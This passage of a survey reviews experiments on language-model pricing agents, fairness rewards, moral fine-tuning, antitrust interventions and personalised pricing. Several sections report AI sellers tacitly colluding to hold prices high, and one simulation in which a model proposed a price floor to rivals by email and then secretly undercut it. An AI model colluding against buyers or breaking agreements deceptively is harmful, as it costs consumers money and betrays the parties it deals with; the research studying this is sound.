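| 4 raw-history agents | 1 | 25% | 1.00 | 0% |

The two markets where sellers split profit exactly equally were the worst for buyers. With four raw-history agents, early attempts to raise the price failed, but from period 74 on all four charged 0.36. With three such agents, the price kept collapsing and recovering, so the sellers split profit slightly less equally and buyers did better.

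Unequal profits among sellers did not reliably help buyers either. In one market where a single seller took 96% of the profit, buyers kept only 10% of the surplus. The sellers competed over who would make each sale, but the winning price stayed high.

Adding sellers had no consistent effect on price. The price reached the maximum with four raw-history agents but fell to competitive levels in all three markets that combined three agents of the raw-history and distribution types. Each market was again run only once, so the number of sellers may not explain the difference.

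### Models from four providers

In each of those markets, all the language-model sellers used the same model, but real competitors might buy agents from different providers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put cheap models from four providers into a market with four slightly different products. Lee switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level. The agents could see all prices from the last 20 periods but could not exchange messages. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each one 20 times for 200 periods.

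The table shows some of the results for the last 50 periods, scaled to 100 potential buyers. Where a cell has two numbers, they are in the same order as the models in the first column.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 8.2 | 102 |
| Joint-profit benchmark | 2.05 | 20.1 | 36 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 16.8 | 24 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 11.0 | 86 |
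| 4 GPT | 2.62 | 6.4 | 29 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.85 / 1.79 | 15.2 / 18.6 | 57 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.63 / 1.47 | 2.4 / 11.3 | 96 |

Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle at a high price. When it competed with DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers settled slightly lower and each earned about 22% more. The gap lasted because Gemini had almost stopped reacting. After the first 30 periods, it cut its price in the period following a new undercut only 22% of the time. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which the company that sets a high price loses sales to followers that charge a little less.

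DeepSeek's extra profit in the mixed market came more from buyers than from Gemini. Each DeepSeek seller earned 7.6 more than in a market of four DeepSeek sellers, and consumer surplus was 29 lower. Each Gemini seller earned only 1.6 less than in an all-Gemini market. Jain's index for the average profits in the mixed market is 0.99, so the leader and the followers shared profit almost equally by that measure.

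GPT did badly against every rival. Its prices kept drifting, and it was often too expensive just after a rival had cut its price and too cheap just after a rival had raised it. DeepSeek hardly benefited from these mistakes, earning 11.3 against GPT and 11.0 against copies of itself, even though GPT's profit fell from 6.4 to 2.4. Buyers did better when DeepSeek competed with GPT than when every seller was DeepSeek.

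In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek when Lee combined all four models. The evidence that Gemini raises prices in mixed markets is weaker, because the effect was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing several combinations. Lee chose the cheapest model from each provider to keep them roughly comparable, so the experiment does not test whether stronger models beat weaker ones.

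The all-Gemini market also produced an outcome that was equal for the sellers but bad for both them and consumers. In four of the 20 runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, far above the price that maximizes joint profit. By Lee's demand formula, each earned about 3.4, less than half the competitive profit, and consumer surplus was about 2 instead of 102. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

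Sellers can also learn to share profit more evenly without giving buyers a better deal. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two agents worked from the same instructions, which another language model revised after each round of simulated markets based on the results. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing, but total profit had not changed significantly. Under the revised instructions, the agents were to favour stable price differences and avoid ties.

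### Do stronger agents gain at weaker ones' expense?

In July 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines in a simulation. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the simulation covered a year on a busy San Francisco street, and the models could email each other under pseudonyms.

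The models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), when the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. But Opus 5 finished the contest with the highest average balance, $11,182. A final balance does not show whether a seller took money from its rivals, charged customers more or ran its business better.

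Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers a more direct measure, although its agents bargained over single items instead of setting prices for a whole market. Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100 and had Claude agents trade their belongings. The employees described what they wanted beforehand and could not intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged real goods based on one all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals.

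Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two versions. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were 12–13% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Within a single deal, every extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer, so the stronger agent's better price came at the other side's expense. In the simulated markets, by contrast, two sellers could both profit from higher prices. A buyer with a weaker agent could also expect to pay more for the same item. But Opus users completed about two more deals each, and additional trades can benefit both sides.

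People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

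Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help either. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, trading with colleagues. Strangers with more money at stake might choose different instructions and look more closely at the prices their agents accept.

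## Sellers rewarded or fine-tuned for fairness

Most pricing agents are designed to pursue only profit or revenue. Because learning algorithms and unmodified language models often settle on high prices, researchers have begun to change that goal. Some add a fairness score to an agent's reward, a method called fairness shaping. Others fine-tune a language model on examples of moral choices, or deduct a penalty from the profits reported to the agent. In simulations, these changes lowered prices or evened out profits, although the evidence for fairness shaping has serious gaps. A seller that starts to give weight to buyers' interests while its rivals do not will usually earn less.

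### A language model that scores every round

In the system that *FairMarket-RL* describes, each seller posts a price from 1 to 10 and a quantity without seeing the other sellers' offers. The buyers then divide their purchases among the offers. After each round, a language model reads a summary of prices, sales, profits, unsold stock and unmet demand, and returns scores between 0 and 1. Each buyer gets a score for how well the round met its demand at a reasonable price. A single score for the whole market reflects how evenly the sellers shared profits and sales. A seller's reward is then

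(price − unit cost) × units sold − a × unmet demand − b × unsold stock + λ₁ × w₁ × buyer score + λ₂ × w₂ × seller score × share of sales

The first product is the seller's profit. The weight a sets the penalty every seller receives for demand that no seller met, and b sets the penalty for a seller's own leftover stock. The buyer score is an average over all buyers. Each seller receives the last bonus in proportion to its share of all units sold. The constants w₁ and w₂ set the size of the two bonuses, and λ₁ and λ₂ rise from 0 to 1 during training, so the agents learn to trade profitably before fairness counts in full. The buyers are also learning agents, and their reward falls with spending and unmet demand and rises with their own fairness score.

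Because the last term includes a seller's share of sales, a seller can gain by outselling its rival even as the fairness score falls. Suppose the language model's fairness score for two sellers equaled Jain's index of their sales. With an even split, the index is 1 and each seller gets half of the full bonus. A seller with 71% of sales lowers the index to 0.85 but gets 60% of the full bonus, the most it can get. The formula therefore rewards a seller for increasing its share up to 71%, unless the language model penalizes uneven sales more than Jain's index does.

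### Testing the scores

The researchers tested the system with two sellers and one buyer over 20,000 rounds. They also ran a version in which both fairness weights stayed at zero.

| | With fairness scores (last 2,000 rounds) | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness to the buyer | 0.88 | 0.35–0.40 |
| Fairness between sellers | 0.87 | 0.35–0.40 |
| Demand met | In full in 92.1% of rounds | About 70% |
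| Sellers' earnings | Nearly equal | Seller 2 about 35% ahead |

With the scores, the sellers' margins were 24–26% and the largest share of sales was 57%. The paper calls the language model's feedback essential for a fair and efficient outcome.

But the same language model supplied the reward and graded the result, so higher scores show that the agents learned to satisfy this grader, as they were trained to do, but not that people would agree with it. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that several models' choices about dividing resources did not match human preferences. Human judges or a plain measure such as consumer surplus would have given a more independent test. The margins don't show fairness either, because the researchers chose the target range of 20–30% themselves and report no competitive price for comparison.

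It is also doubtful that equal profit was the fair result. Seller 1 started each round with 8 to 25 units and Seller 2 with 10 to 30, which gives averages of 16.5 and 20 if every number is equally likely. If both sold everything at the same margin, Seller 2 would earn 21% more. The difference in stock could therefore account for about 60% of the 35% profit gap. Without the fairness scores, Seller 2 earned about 11% more per unit of stock than Seller 1. If the scores made total profits equal, Seller 2 earned 17.5% less per unit. A seller that had paid for the extra stock might reasonably prefer the outcome without the scores.

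The figure of 92.1% for met demand does not fit the described market. The buyer wanted between 20 and 50 units. If the program drew stock and demand independently and evenly from the stated ranges, the two sellers together had enough stock to meet demand in full in only about 56% of rounds. They had enough for only about 88% of all the units the buyer wanted, so the figure is too high even if it refers to units instead of rounds. Either the stated ranges or the result must be wrong, or the program drew the numbers in some other way.

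The timing raises a similar problem. According to the paper, the agents' behaviour changed exactly when the fairness weights rose, and the weight on fairness between sellers reached its maximum around round 4,500. But under the schedule given elsewhere in the paper, that weight does not start to rise until round 6,000.

The researchers compared using the language model's scores as a fairness reward only with using no fairness reward. A short formula, such as Jain's index combined with a penalty for high prices, might have worked just as well and would have needed less computation.

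### Neighbourhood electricity markets

The same team later applied the system to households that sell each other solar power. In *Scalable Fairness Shaping*, Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025) simulated hourly auctions in three communities. Households could also buy from the grid and sell their surplus to it.

| Community | Length | Traded locally | Profit per solar household | Consumers' bills compared with buying only from the grid |
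|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 solar households, 2 consumers | 30 days | 54% | $170–177 | – |
| 10 solar households, 3 consumers | 90 days | 54% | $120–220 | 27–28% lower |
| 10 solar households (3 with batteries), 3 consumers, European data | 90 days | 54% | About $160, or $240 with a battery | About 30% lower |

The language model now scored how little the community relied on the grid, how evenly sellers shared sales, and how similar prices were. None of these scores depends on how high prices are.

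Jadhav and colleagues did not run the market without the fairness scores, so the lower bills are not evidence that the scores helped. Consumers save whenever a neighbour sells below the grid's price, even if every seller cares only about profit.

The bills are also hard to believe. In the second community, the three consumers paid $295–325 a month each, or $2,790 in total over 90 days. The community traded only 4,220 kWh in that time. Even if those three had bought all of it, they would have paid 66 cents per kWh for power that households offered at 10 to 30 cents.

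### Fine-tuning a seller on moral choices

A language model already arrives with tendencies of its own, and fine-tuning can change them by training the model further on example answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, made a self-interested and a moral version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way. The examples came from a game in which one player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the other sees this choice and responds. The researchers calculated the best strategy for each version from

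(1 − κ) × expected own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The self-interested version has κ = 0, so only the expected payoff counts. The moral version has κ = 0.5, which gives equal weight to the expected payoff and to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, a question associated with Immanuel Kant.

In one of the games, two cooperators get 81 each and two defectors get 38 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. Each player is equally likely to move first or second. At the cooperation rates seen in an earlier experiment, a player who opens with cooperation can expect an average of 51.2 by exploiting a partner's cooperation and 49.7 by returning it. If both players used the same strategy, they would average 62 each by exploiting cooperation and 81 each by returning it. Under the formula, the moral version should therefore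 return cooperation and the self-interested version should exploit it.

Lu and colleagues trained each version on 400 games of this kind, with the reasoning written out step by step. They then put the agents in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-profit price is 1.93. Each pairing played three runs of 300 rounds under each of two instructions. One was to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume.

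The prices below are averages over the last 20 rounds. Profits and consumer surplus follow from the market's demand formula at those average prices.

| Instruction | Sellers | Price | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect profit | 2 unmodified GPT-4o | 1.84 | 33.2 | 39 |
| Protect profit | 2 self-interested | 1.73 | 31.1 | 49 |
| Protect profit | 2 moral | 1.64 | 28.6 | 56 |
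| Protect profit | Moral / self-interested | 1.68 / 1.66 | 28.5 / 30.5 | 54 |
| Consider undercutting | 2 unmodified GPT-4o | 1.53 | 24.5 | 66 |
| Consider undercutting | 2 self-interested | 1.48 | 22.4 | 71 |
| Consider undercutting | 2 moral | 1.44 | 20.7 | 75 |
| Consider undercutting | Moral / self-interested | 1.49 / 1.48 | 22.7 / 23.0 | 70 |

Under the instruction to protect profit, the moral agent earned about 7% less than its self-interested rival. Switching to the self-interested version would have raised its owner's earnings from 28.5 to 31.1 against a self-interested rival and from 28.6 to 30.5 against a moral one. Under the other instruction, the moral version earned about the same as the self-interested version against a self-interested rival (22.7 and 22.4), but 2.3 less against a moral one. With three runs per pairing, the smaller of these differences could easily be due to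 chance.

The moral agent charged slightly more than its self-interested rival. Lu and colleagues report that it tended to pick a price and stick to it, which let the rival keep its own price high and earn more. This is a mild version of the anchor-and-harvest pattern that Bichler and colleagues saw in language-model sellers.

The instruction affected prices more than the fine-tuning did. With unmodified GPT-4o, switching to the instruction about undercutting lowered the price from 1.84 to 1.53, while moral fine-tuning under the original instruction lowered it only to 1.64. More than half of the reduction from fine-tuning also appeared in the self-interested version, so that reduction may have had little to do with morality.

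### Concern for a rival can raise prices

Lu and colleagues consider the moral agents' low prices consistent with a preference for behaviour that everyone could adopt. I think their own formula favours higher prices, because it has each seller consider what it would earn if its rival charged the same price. In the training games, cooperation benefits the other player, but in a market with two sellers the other player is the rival, and the formula leaves out the buyers.

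With κ = 0.5, two sellers that followed the formula exactly would each charge about 1.71, just over halfway from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. They would do so even in a single round, with no threat of punishment. The moral agents charged less when they faced each other, so something other than the formula must have kept their prices down.

An aversion to unequal profits can have an even stronger effect. Suppose a seller's reward is its own profit minus half of any lead over its rival. Whenever it is ahead, its reward is the average of the two sellers' profits. If both sellers are rewarded this way and charge the price that maximizes their combined profit, neither gains by undercutting, because that would lower the combined profit. Every common price between 1.47 and 1.93 is also stable.

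GPT-4o's choices in the researchers' test games fitted a model in which it subtracted 61% of any lead over the other player from its own payoff, compared with 24% for people. It also charged the highest prices, but a larger subtraction did not always go with higher prices. The moral version subtracted 44% and the self-interested version 22%, yet the moral version charged less when each faced a copy of itself.

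### Warnings, hidden penalties and an extra seller

Other interventions make high prices less attractive without asking the agent to be fair. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three of them on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same market and pair of instructions. One added a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. Another deducted a penalty from profits without telling the agents. The last added a third seller that charged a random price close to 1.47.

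The hidden penalty grows when overcharging persists. The program keeps a running total for each seller. Each period, it carries over 90% of the old total and adds 15% of the latest overcharge, which is the number of units sold times the amount by which the price exceeds 1.47. It then multiplies the total by a probability of detection and deducts the result from the seller's profit. The probability starts at 2% and rises when the average price stays well above the competitive level or when prices go up. If both sellers kept charging 1.73, each would earn 31.2 before the penalty and 26.0 after it.

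The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods, from seven runs per cell. The last three columns refer to the instruction to protect profit. Profit and consumer surplus again follow from the demand formula.

| Intervention | Price, consider undercutting | Price, protect profit | Runs above the competitive price | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 1.73 | 100% | 31.2 | 48 |
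| Warning | 1.45 | 1.58 | 86% | 26.6 | 61 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.43 | 1.51 | 43% | 22.6 | 68 |
| Random third seller | 1.29 | 1.33 | 0% | 12.4 | 92 |

Each seller's profit fell by 8.6 under the hidden penalty. Only about 1.1 of this was the deduction itself, equal to 4.7% of profit before the deduction, and the rest went to buyers through lower prices. Sellers could have earned more under the same rule by coordinating on a steady price of about 1.65, which would have left each with 26.9 after the penalty. The agents' notes contain no clear sign that they had inferred there was a regulator. They saw only that high prices earned less than before, and they ended up charging less than the penalty alone required.

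Adding a third seller had the largest effect and cost the other two the most. It lowered the competitive price to 1.39, and the language models charged less than that. Some of the gain in consumer surplus comes from having a third product to choose from. Garra points out that a penalty needs only a rule, while this intervention requires a real business willing to sell in the market.

All these results come from one model. Garra tested whether the gap between the two instructions was statistically significant under each intervention, but did not test whether the interventions lowered prices. With seven runs, the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that the wording no longer matters. Where agents already charged less than the competitive price, the warning and the penalty did not lower prices further.

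### Adopting a fairness reward alone

A regulator can impose a penalty on every seller at once. A seller that wanted to be fair could also program a similar deduction into its own agent's reward, without actually paying a penalty. It would lose money only from charging a lower price and from how its rivals respond to that price.

Suppose a seller in this market maximises its profit plus 0.2 times consumer surplus. The table compares the outcomes when neither, one or both sellers do so, assuming each picks its best price for a single round.

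| Who values consumer surplus | Price of A / B | Profit of A / B | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.47 / 1.47 | 22.3 / 22.3 | 71.5 |
| Only A | 1.41 / 1.45 | 20.9 / 19.7 | 75.8 |
| Both | 1.38 / 1.38 | 18.4 / 18.4 | 79.9 |

If only seller A adopts the fairness reward, A loses about 6% of its profit and B loses about 12%, although B's own reward hasn't changed. A's lower price takes customers from B, and B then wins some of them back by cutting its own price. Each seller earns more without the fairness reward, whatever the other does. The sellers also earn more when neither has it than when both do, so A would still lose profit if B followed its example.

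The result can be different when companies choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied companies that decide in advance how much weight to give consumer surplus. A company that commits to producing more can induce its rivals to produce less, so in the model every company chooses a positive weight, and all of them earn lower profits. A monopolist can also use such a commitment to keep a newcomer out, leaving buyers with fewer sellers. Pricing agents, however, set prices, and a rival usually responds to a low price by lowering its own.

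A company might still adopt a social objective first if it expected others to follow. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes situations in which companies could all adopt such an objective or all ignore it, and one company's early commitment could lead the others to adopt it. This requires each company to prefer having the objective when its rival has it, which isn't the case in the table above.

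Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, analyse a harsher version of the problem. People in their model choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can also defect, and each side can see which one the other uses. The restricted AI makes cooperation possible, but selfish people exploit those who use it. This disadvantage makes cooperative people rarer over time, until nobody wants the restricted AI. People can prevent this by refusing to deal with anyone who uses the unrestricted AI, but competing shops cannot refuse to have a rival.

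A fair seller's best chance of recovering the cost of fairness comes from buyers, because they can choose whom they deal with. In the model in *Corporate Social Responsibility, Profits, and Welfare in a Duopolistic Market* (Breton, Crettez and Hayek, 2021), customers will pay more for a product if the company has a social objective, and having one is then generally profitable. In the two-seller market, A would earn as much as it did without the fairness reward if customers valued its product about 0.04 more (less than 3% of its price) because A treats them fairly. But customers see the price and not the reward, so they would need a reason to believe the seller's claim to be fair.

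Sellers have a better financial reason to be fair to each other. If only one seller adopts the aversion to being ahead, it still charges 1.47 in a single round against a rival that only wants profit, and it loses nothing. If the rival adopts the aversion too, both can charge the price that maximizes their joint profit, which raises their profits by half at buyers' expense. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns of a possible race to the bottom when people can freely choose the preferences of the agents that bargain for them. With pricing agents, the danger for buyers is that sellers choose preferences that stop their agents from competing.

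## Fairness among buyers when sellers set personal prices

In most of the markets described so far, a seller charges every buyer the same price at any moment. With personalised pricing, software predicts how much each buyer would pay and sets a separate price for them. Detailed data are valuable because the seller loses the sale if the prediction is too high and earns less than it could if the prediction is too low. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) cites an estimate that Netflix could have raised its profit by about 13% by basing prices on people's web browsing, but hardly at all by using only demographic data. Sellers often present personal prices as discounts in an email or an app, which is less likely to anger customers who pay more.

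Suppose a seller has two customers, one richer and one poorer. At a price of p, the richer one buys 12 − p units and the poorer one buys 8 − p. The units cost nothing to supply. The table compares the most profitable single price with the most profitable personal prices.

| | Single price | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price, richer / poorer | 5 / 5 | 6 / 4 |
| Units bought, richer / poorer | 7 / 3 | 6 / 4 |
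| Consumer surplus, richer / poorer | 24.5 / 4.5 | 18 / 8 |
| Profit | 50 | 52 |

Personal prices are less fair if fairness means equal prices, but fairer if it means that both customers buy or gain similar amounts. They also leave the two customers slightly worse off in total, by 3, while the seller gains 2.

A compromise is to limit how much prices may differ. *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (2022) proposes capping either the difference between a monopolist's highest and lowest prices or their ratio. If the prices in the example could differ by at most 1, the seller would charge 5.5 and 4.5. The customers' combined surplus would rise from 26 to 27.25, but the poorer customer's would fall from 8 to 6.1.

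*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* instead compares how often different groups buy, a standard it describes as well suited to education, consumer credit and health care. This standard has a weakness too, since a price so high that nobody buys would satisfy it.

### An agent rewarded for equal prices

In *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing* (2018), Maestre and colleagues at the Spanish bank BBVA made equality between customer groups part of a pricing agent's reward. Their Q-learning agent had no rivals and sold to four simulated groups. One part of its reward was highest when the sale price was close to a target price, and the other was highest when a fairness score was close to its own target.

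The score is a variant of Jain's index. It uses the distance between each group's average price and the highest allowed price, so a given gap lowers the score less when prices are low. If the highest price is 10, average prices of 2 and 4 score 0.98, but 6 and 8 score only 0.90. The ordinary index would reverse these two scores. But equal prices score 1 at any level below the maximum.

| What the agent aimed for | Revenue | Fairness score | Average price for groups 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 |
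|---|---|---|---|
| High prices only | 2,485 | 0.62 | 5.8 / 2.0 / 9.5 / 9.8 |
| High prices and a score of 0.75 | 2,249 | 0.76 | 5.5 / 2.1 / 8.5 / 6.6 |
| High prices and a score of 0.90 | 2,031 | 0.88 | 5.6 / 2.0 / 6.6 / 6.8 |
| A score of 1 only | 995 | 0.99 | 2.7 / 2.9 / 2.6 / 2.7 |
| Nothing (random prices) | 1,179 | 0.97 | 5.4 / 5.5 / 5.4 / 5.5 |

Raising the score from 0.62 to 0.76 cost 9% of revenue, and raising it to 0.88 cost 18%. The gain in equality came almost entirely from groups 3 and 4 paying less. Group 2 paid about the same in all three cases.

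The agent that reached almost complete equality earned 60% less revenue, but it had no incentive to earn anything. By the study's demand formulas, a single price of about 7 would earn roughly a third less than the best personal prices if the four groups were equal in size. The reported rejection rates suggest that they were not quite equal, so this figure is rough. The seller would get a perfect fairness score at that price, even though group 2 would accept only about 3% of offers, compared with 72% at the price that earns the most from that group.

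Random prices score 0.97 because the index compares group averages. Two people in the same group could pay 2 and 9 without lowering the score, so the index can miss most of the inequality between individuals. The revenue figures may also not apply to ordinary customers, because the simulated groups are unusual: group 3 buys more as the price rises, and group 4 does not react to price at all.

Later studies modeled several sellers instead of one. *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (2024) simulated four companies, each with two groups of customers. Companies that took fairness into account sometimes changed their prices considerably and still earned about as much as before. In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, a regulator adjusts the incentives of competing companies so that they choose fairer prices themselves.

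### Rivals that compete for each buyer

Personal prices can benefit every buyer when sellers compete. Rhodes and Zhou illustrate this with a 1988 model by Thisse and Vives. The model has a street one kilometre long with a shop at each end and buyers spread evenly along it. A product is worth 1 less to a buyer for each kilometre between the buyer and the shop, and the products cost nothing to supply. If each shop must charge everyone the same price, both charge 1.

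With personal prices, the shops compete for each buyer separately. If a buyer lives 0.2 km from one shop and 0.8 km from the other, the nearer shop can charge 0.6 and keep the customer even if the farther one gives its product away. A buyer in the middle pays nothing. The average price falls to 0.5, and nobody pays more than 1.

This result depends on where buyers live. If more of them live near the middle, each shop has more customers who would readily switch, so the single price falls below 1. Personal prices stay the same, so buyers near the ends now pay more than they would under a single price. Distance can also represent taste. In that case, under personal prices, buyers who see the products as close substitutes pay less than those who strongly prefer one. A rich buyer who likes both products may therefore pay less than a poorer one who likes only one of them.

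Rhodes and Zhou prove that, under fairly general conditions, personal prices still help buyers as a group if everyone would buy something at the single price. They can harm buyers as a group when high costs keep some people out of the market. In three of their numerical examples with two sellers, this happened once the single price excluded about 18%, 24% or 29% of buyers. As costs rise, more buyers find only one product worth its cost. The seller of that product is then effectively a monopolist and can charge each of them the most they would pay.

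Buyers can lose more when only some sellers have the data to personalise prices than when all or none of them do.

### Rivals that make the same mistakes

These models assume that sellers know exactly what each buyer would pay, but real predictions contain errors. Competition protects buyers from some of them. If one ride-hailing app wrongly predicts that a customer will pay full price, another may still offer a discount. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when competing sellers make the same mistake, which can occur when they train on similar data, start from the same pre-trained model or buy software from the same supplier.

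In their model, two sellers offer identical goods. Each seller uses an algorithm to predict whether a buyer would pay the regular price, and offers a discount to those it predicts would not. In the following example, the regular price is 3, the discounted price is 1, and costs are zero. Of 100 buyers, 75 would pay 3, and the other 25 would pay at least 1 but less than 3. Each algorithm is right 80% of the time. If the two offers differ, 10% of the buyers who would pay 3 accept the higher price anyway, perhaps because they checked only one app.

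| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid by the 75 | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Buyers among the other 25 who get an affordable offer | 24 | 20 |
| Sellers' combined profit | 200 | 215 |

Both sellers wrongly withhold the discount from a low-budget buyer 4% of the time if their errors are independent (0.2 × 0.2), but 20% of the time if their errors are identical. The buyers who would pay 3 also lose from identical errors, because they are less likely to get a mistaken discount from at least one seller. Jo and colleagues prove that more correlated errors always make buyers worse off, as long as the algorithms are imperfect and both sellers follow them.

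Correlation does not always suit the sellers. A seller that charges the regular price wants its rival to do the same, so that it doesn't lose the customer. A seller that offers a discount would rather have a rival that doesn't. The first concern matters more when buyers compare prices carefully. Sellers prefer correlated errors if

σ < (Rθ − 1) / (2θ(R − 1))

where σ is the chance that a buyer who could pay the regular price takes the dearer of two offers, R is the profit per sale at the regular price divided by that at the discounted price, and θ is the share of buyers who would pay the regular price. In the example, R is 3 and θ is 0.75, so the limit is 0.42. The actual σ of 0.1 is well below it.

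Sellers may even give up accuracy to match each other. By the model's formulas, the two sellers in the example would earn as much from identical algorithms that are right 60% of the time as from independent ones that are right 71% of the time (Jo and colleagues give 72% instead of 71%). The identical pair would make an affordable offer to 60% of low-budget buyers, compared with 92% for the independent pair.

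Sellers would not necessarily end up with the worse algorithms. If independent algorithms are more accurate, it is always stable for both sellers to use them, because the first to switch away from them would lose money unless its rival followed.

Jo and colleagues tested these incentives on 2018 US census data, using algorithms that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Two simulated companies each trained on their own random half of the California training data. They could choose logistic regression, a simple formula that weights each characteristic, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The researchers chose settings that made the forest more accurate, but two logistic regressions agreed with each other more often. When price differences were large and buyers compared offers carefully, both companies earned more if both used logistic regression, despite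 its lower accuracy.

In another test, one company had data from Texas and the other from Florida. Each could replace part of its data with a shared California dataset in which the researchers had altered a quarter of the labels. With R at 6 and σ at 0.1, the only stable choice was for one company to take 90% of its data from the flawed shared source and the other 70%. With R at 10, both used nothing else. (Such ratios are less extreme than they sound, because they refer to profit. If a product costs 9 to supply, prices of 10 and 15 bring profits of 1 and 6 per sale, so R is 6 although the dearer price is only one and a half times the cheaper one.)

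The tests used income as a stand-in for willingness to pay and involved no real customers or prices. They therefore show that the incentive can arise with ordinary prediction methods, but not that companies act on it. Matching is also harder to sustain with more sellers. In an extension of the model, large groups keep using the same algorithm only if buyers are very sensitive to price and most would pay the regular price.

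### When equal-price rules soften competition

A rule requiring equal prices would prevent the harm from personal prices, but it would also remove their benefits. On the street with evenly spread buyers, it would double the average price from 0.5 to 1, and nobody would pay less.

*Fairness Regulation of Prices in Competitive Markets* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rule that limits how much a seller's prices can differ between its own loyal customers and a rival's. An example, which is not from the paper, shows how such a rule can backfire. Two towns have 100 customers each, and each town has its own seller. Customers would pay up to 10, and they switch to the other town's seller only if that saves them more than 6. Supplying them costs nothing.

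Without a rule, each seller can offer very low prices in the other town, so neither can charge its home customers more than 6. Under an equal-price rule, a seller that wants to win customers from a rival charging 10 has to charge everyone less than 4. It would then earn less than 800 from both towns combined, compared with 1,000 from charging its home customers 10. Both sellers therefore charge 10, so all customers pay the same price, but each pays 4 more than without the rule.

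In UNSW BusinessThink's *How banning loyalty penalties can help*, Fu describes this as tacit collusion not to undercut. The researchers suggest combining the rule with a price cap. In the example, a cap of 6 would return the price to its previous level.

Yang and colleagues find that the rule can benefit both sellers and buyers when competition is intense. Sellers earn more because they compete less for each other's customers, and buyers save the cost of constantly switching sellers.

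This seems to conflict with Rhodes and Zhou's model, in which a single price protects buyers when sellers have a lot of market power. The effect of an equal-price rule depends on why sellers offer low prices. If a buyer has no acceptable alternative, the seller mainly uses personal data to charge more, and the rule can help. If the low prices are offers to a rival's customers, they also limit what the rival can charge, and a rule that discourages them can raise prices for everyone.

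### Two British rules

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, introduced a rule of this kind in 2009. Each region had an established electricity supplier with many loyal customers, and other suppliers offered discounts to win them. The rule limited how much a supplier's prices could differ between its home region and elsewhere. Ofgem expected home customers to get the better deals available elsewhere. According to Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, suppliers instead found it more profitable to offer customers elsewhere the same deals as their home customers. Waddams (2012) reported growing evidence that the rule had dampened competition, and Hviid and Waddams Price, in *Non-Discrimination Clauses in the Retail Energy Sector*, also judged that it probably had.

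A rule for home and car insurance had better results. Since January 2022, British insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), economists at the Financial Conduct Authority, which made the rule, assessed its effects in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They found that the average price gap between existing and new home insurance customers fell from £95 to £49. In car insurance, the average price rose by £111 for new customers and £23 for existing ones during a period of high inflation. After adjusting for inflation and other influences, they estimated that the rule had lowered the average car insurance price by £6.63 per policy, but they found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

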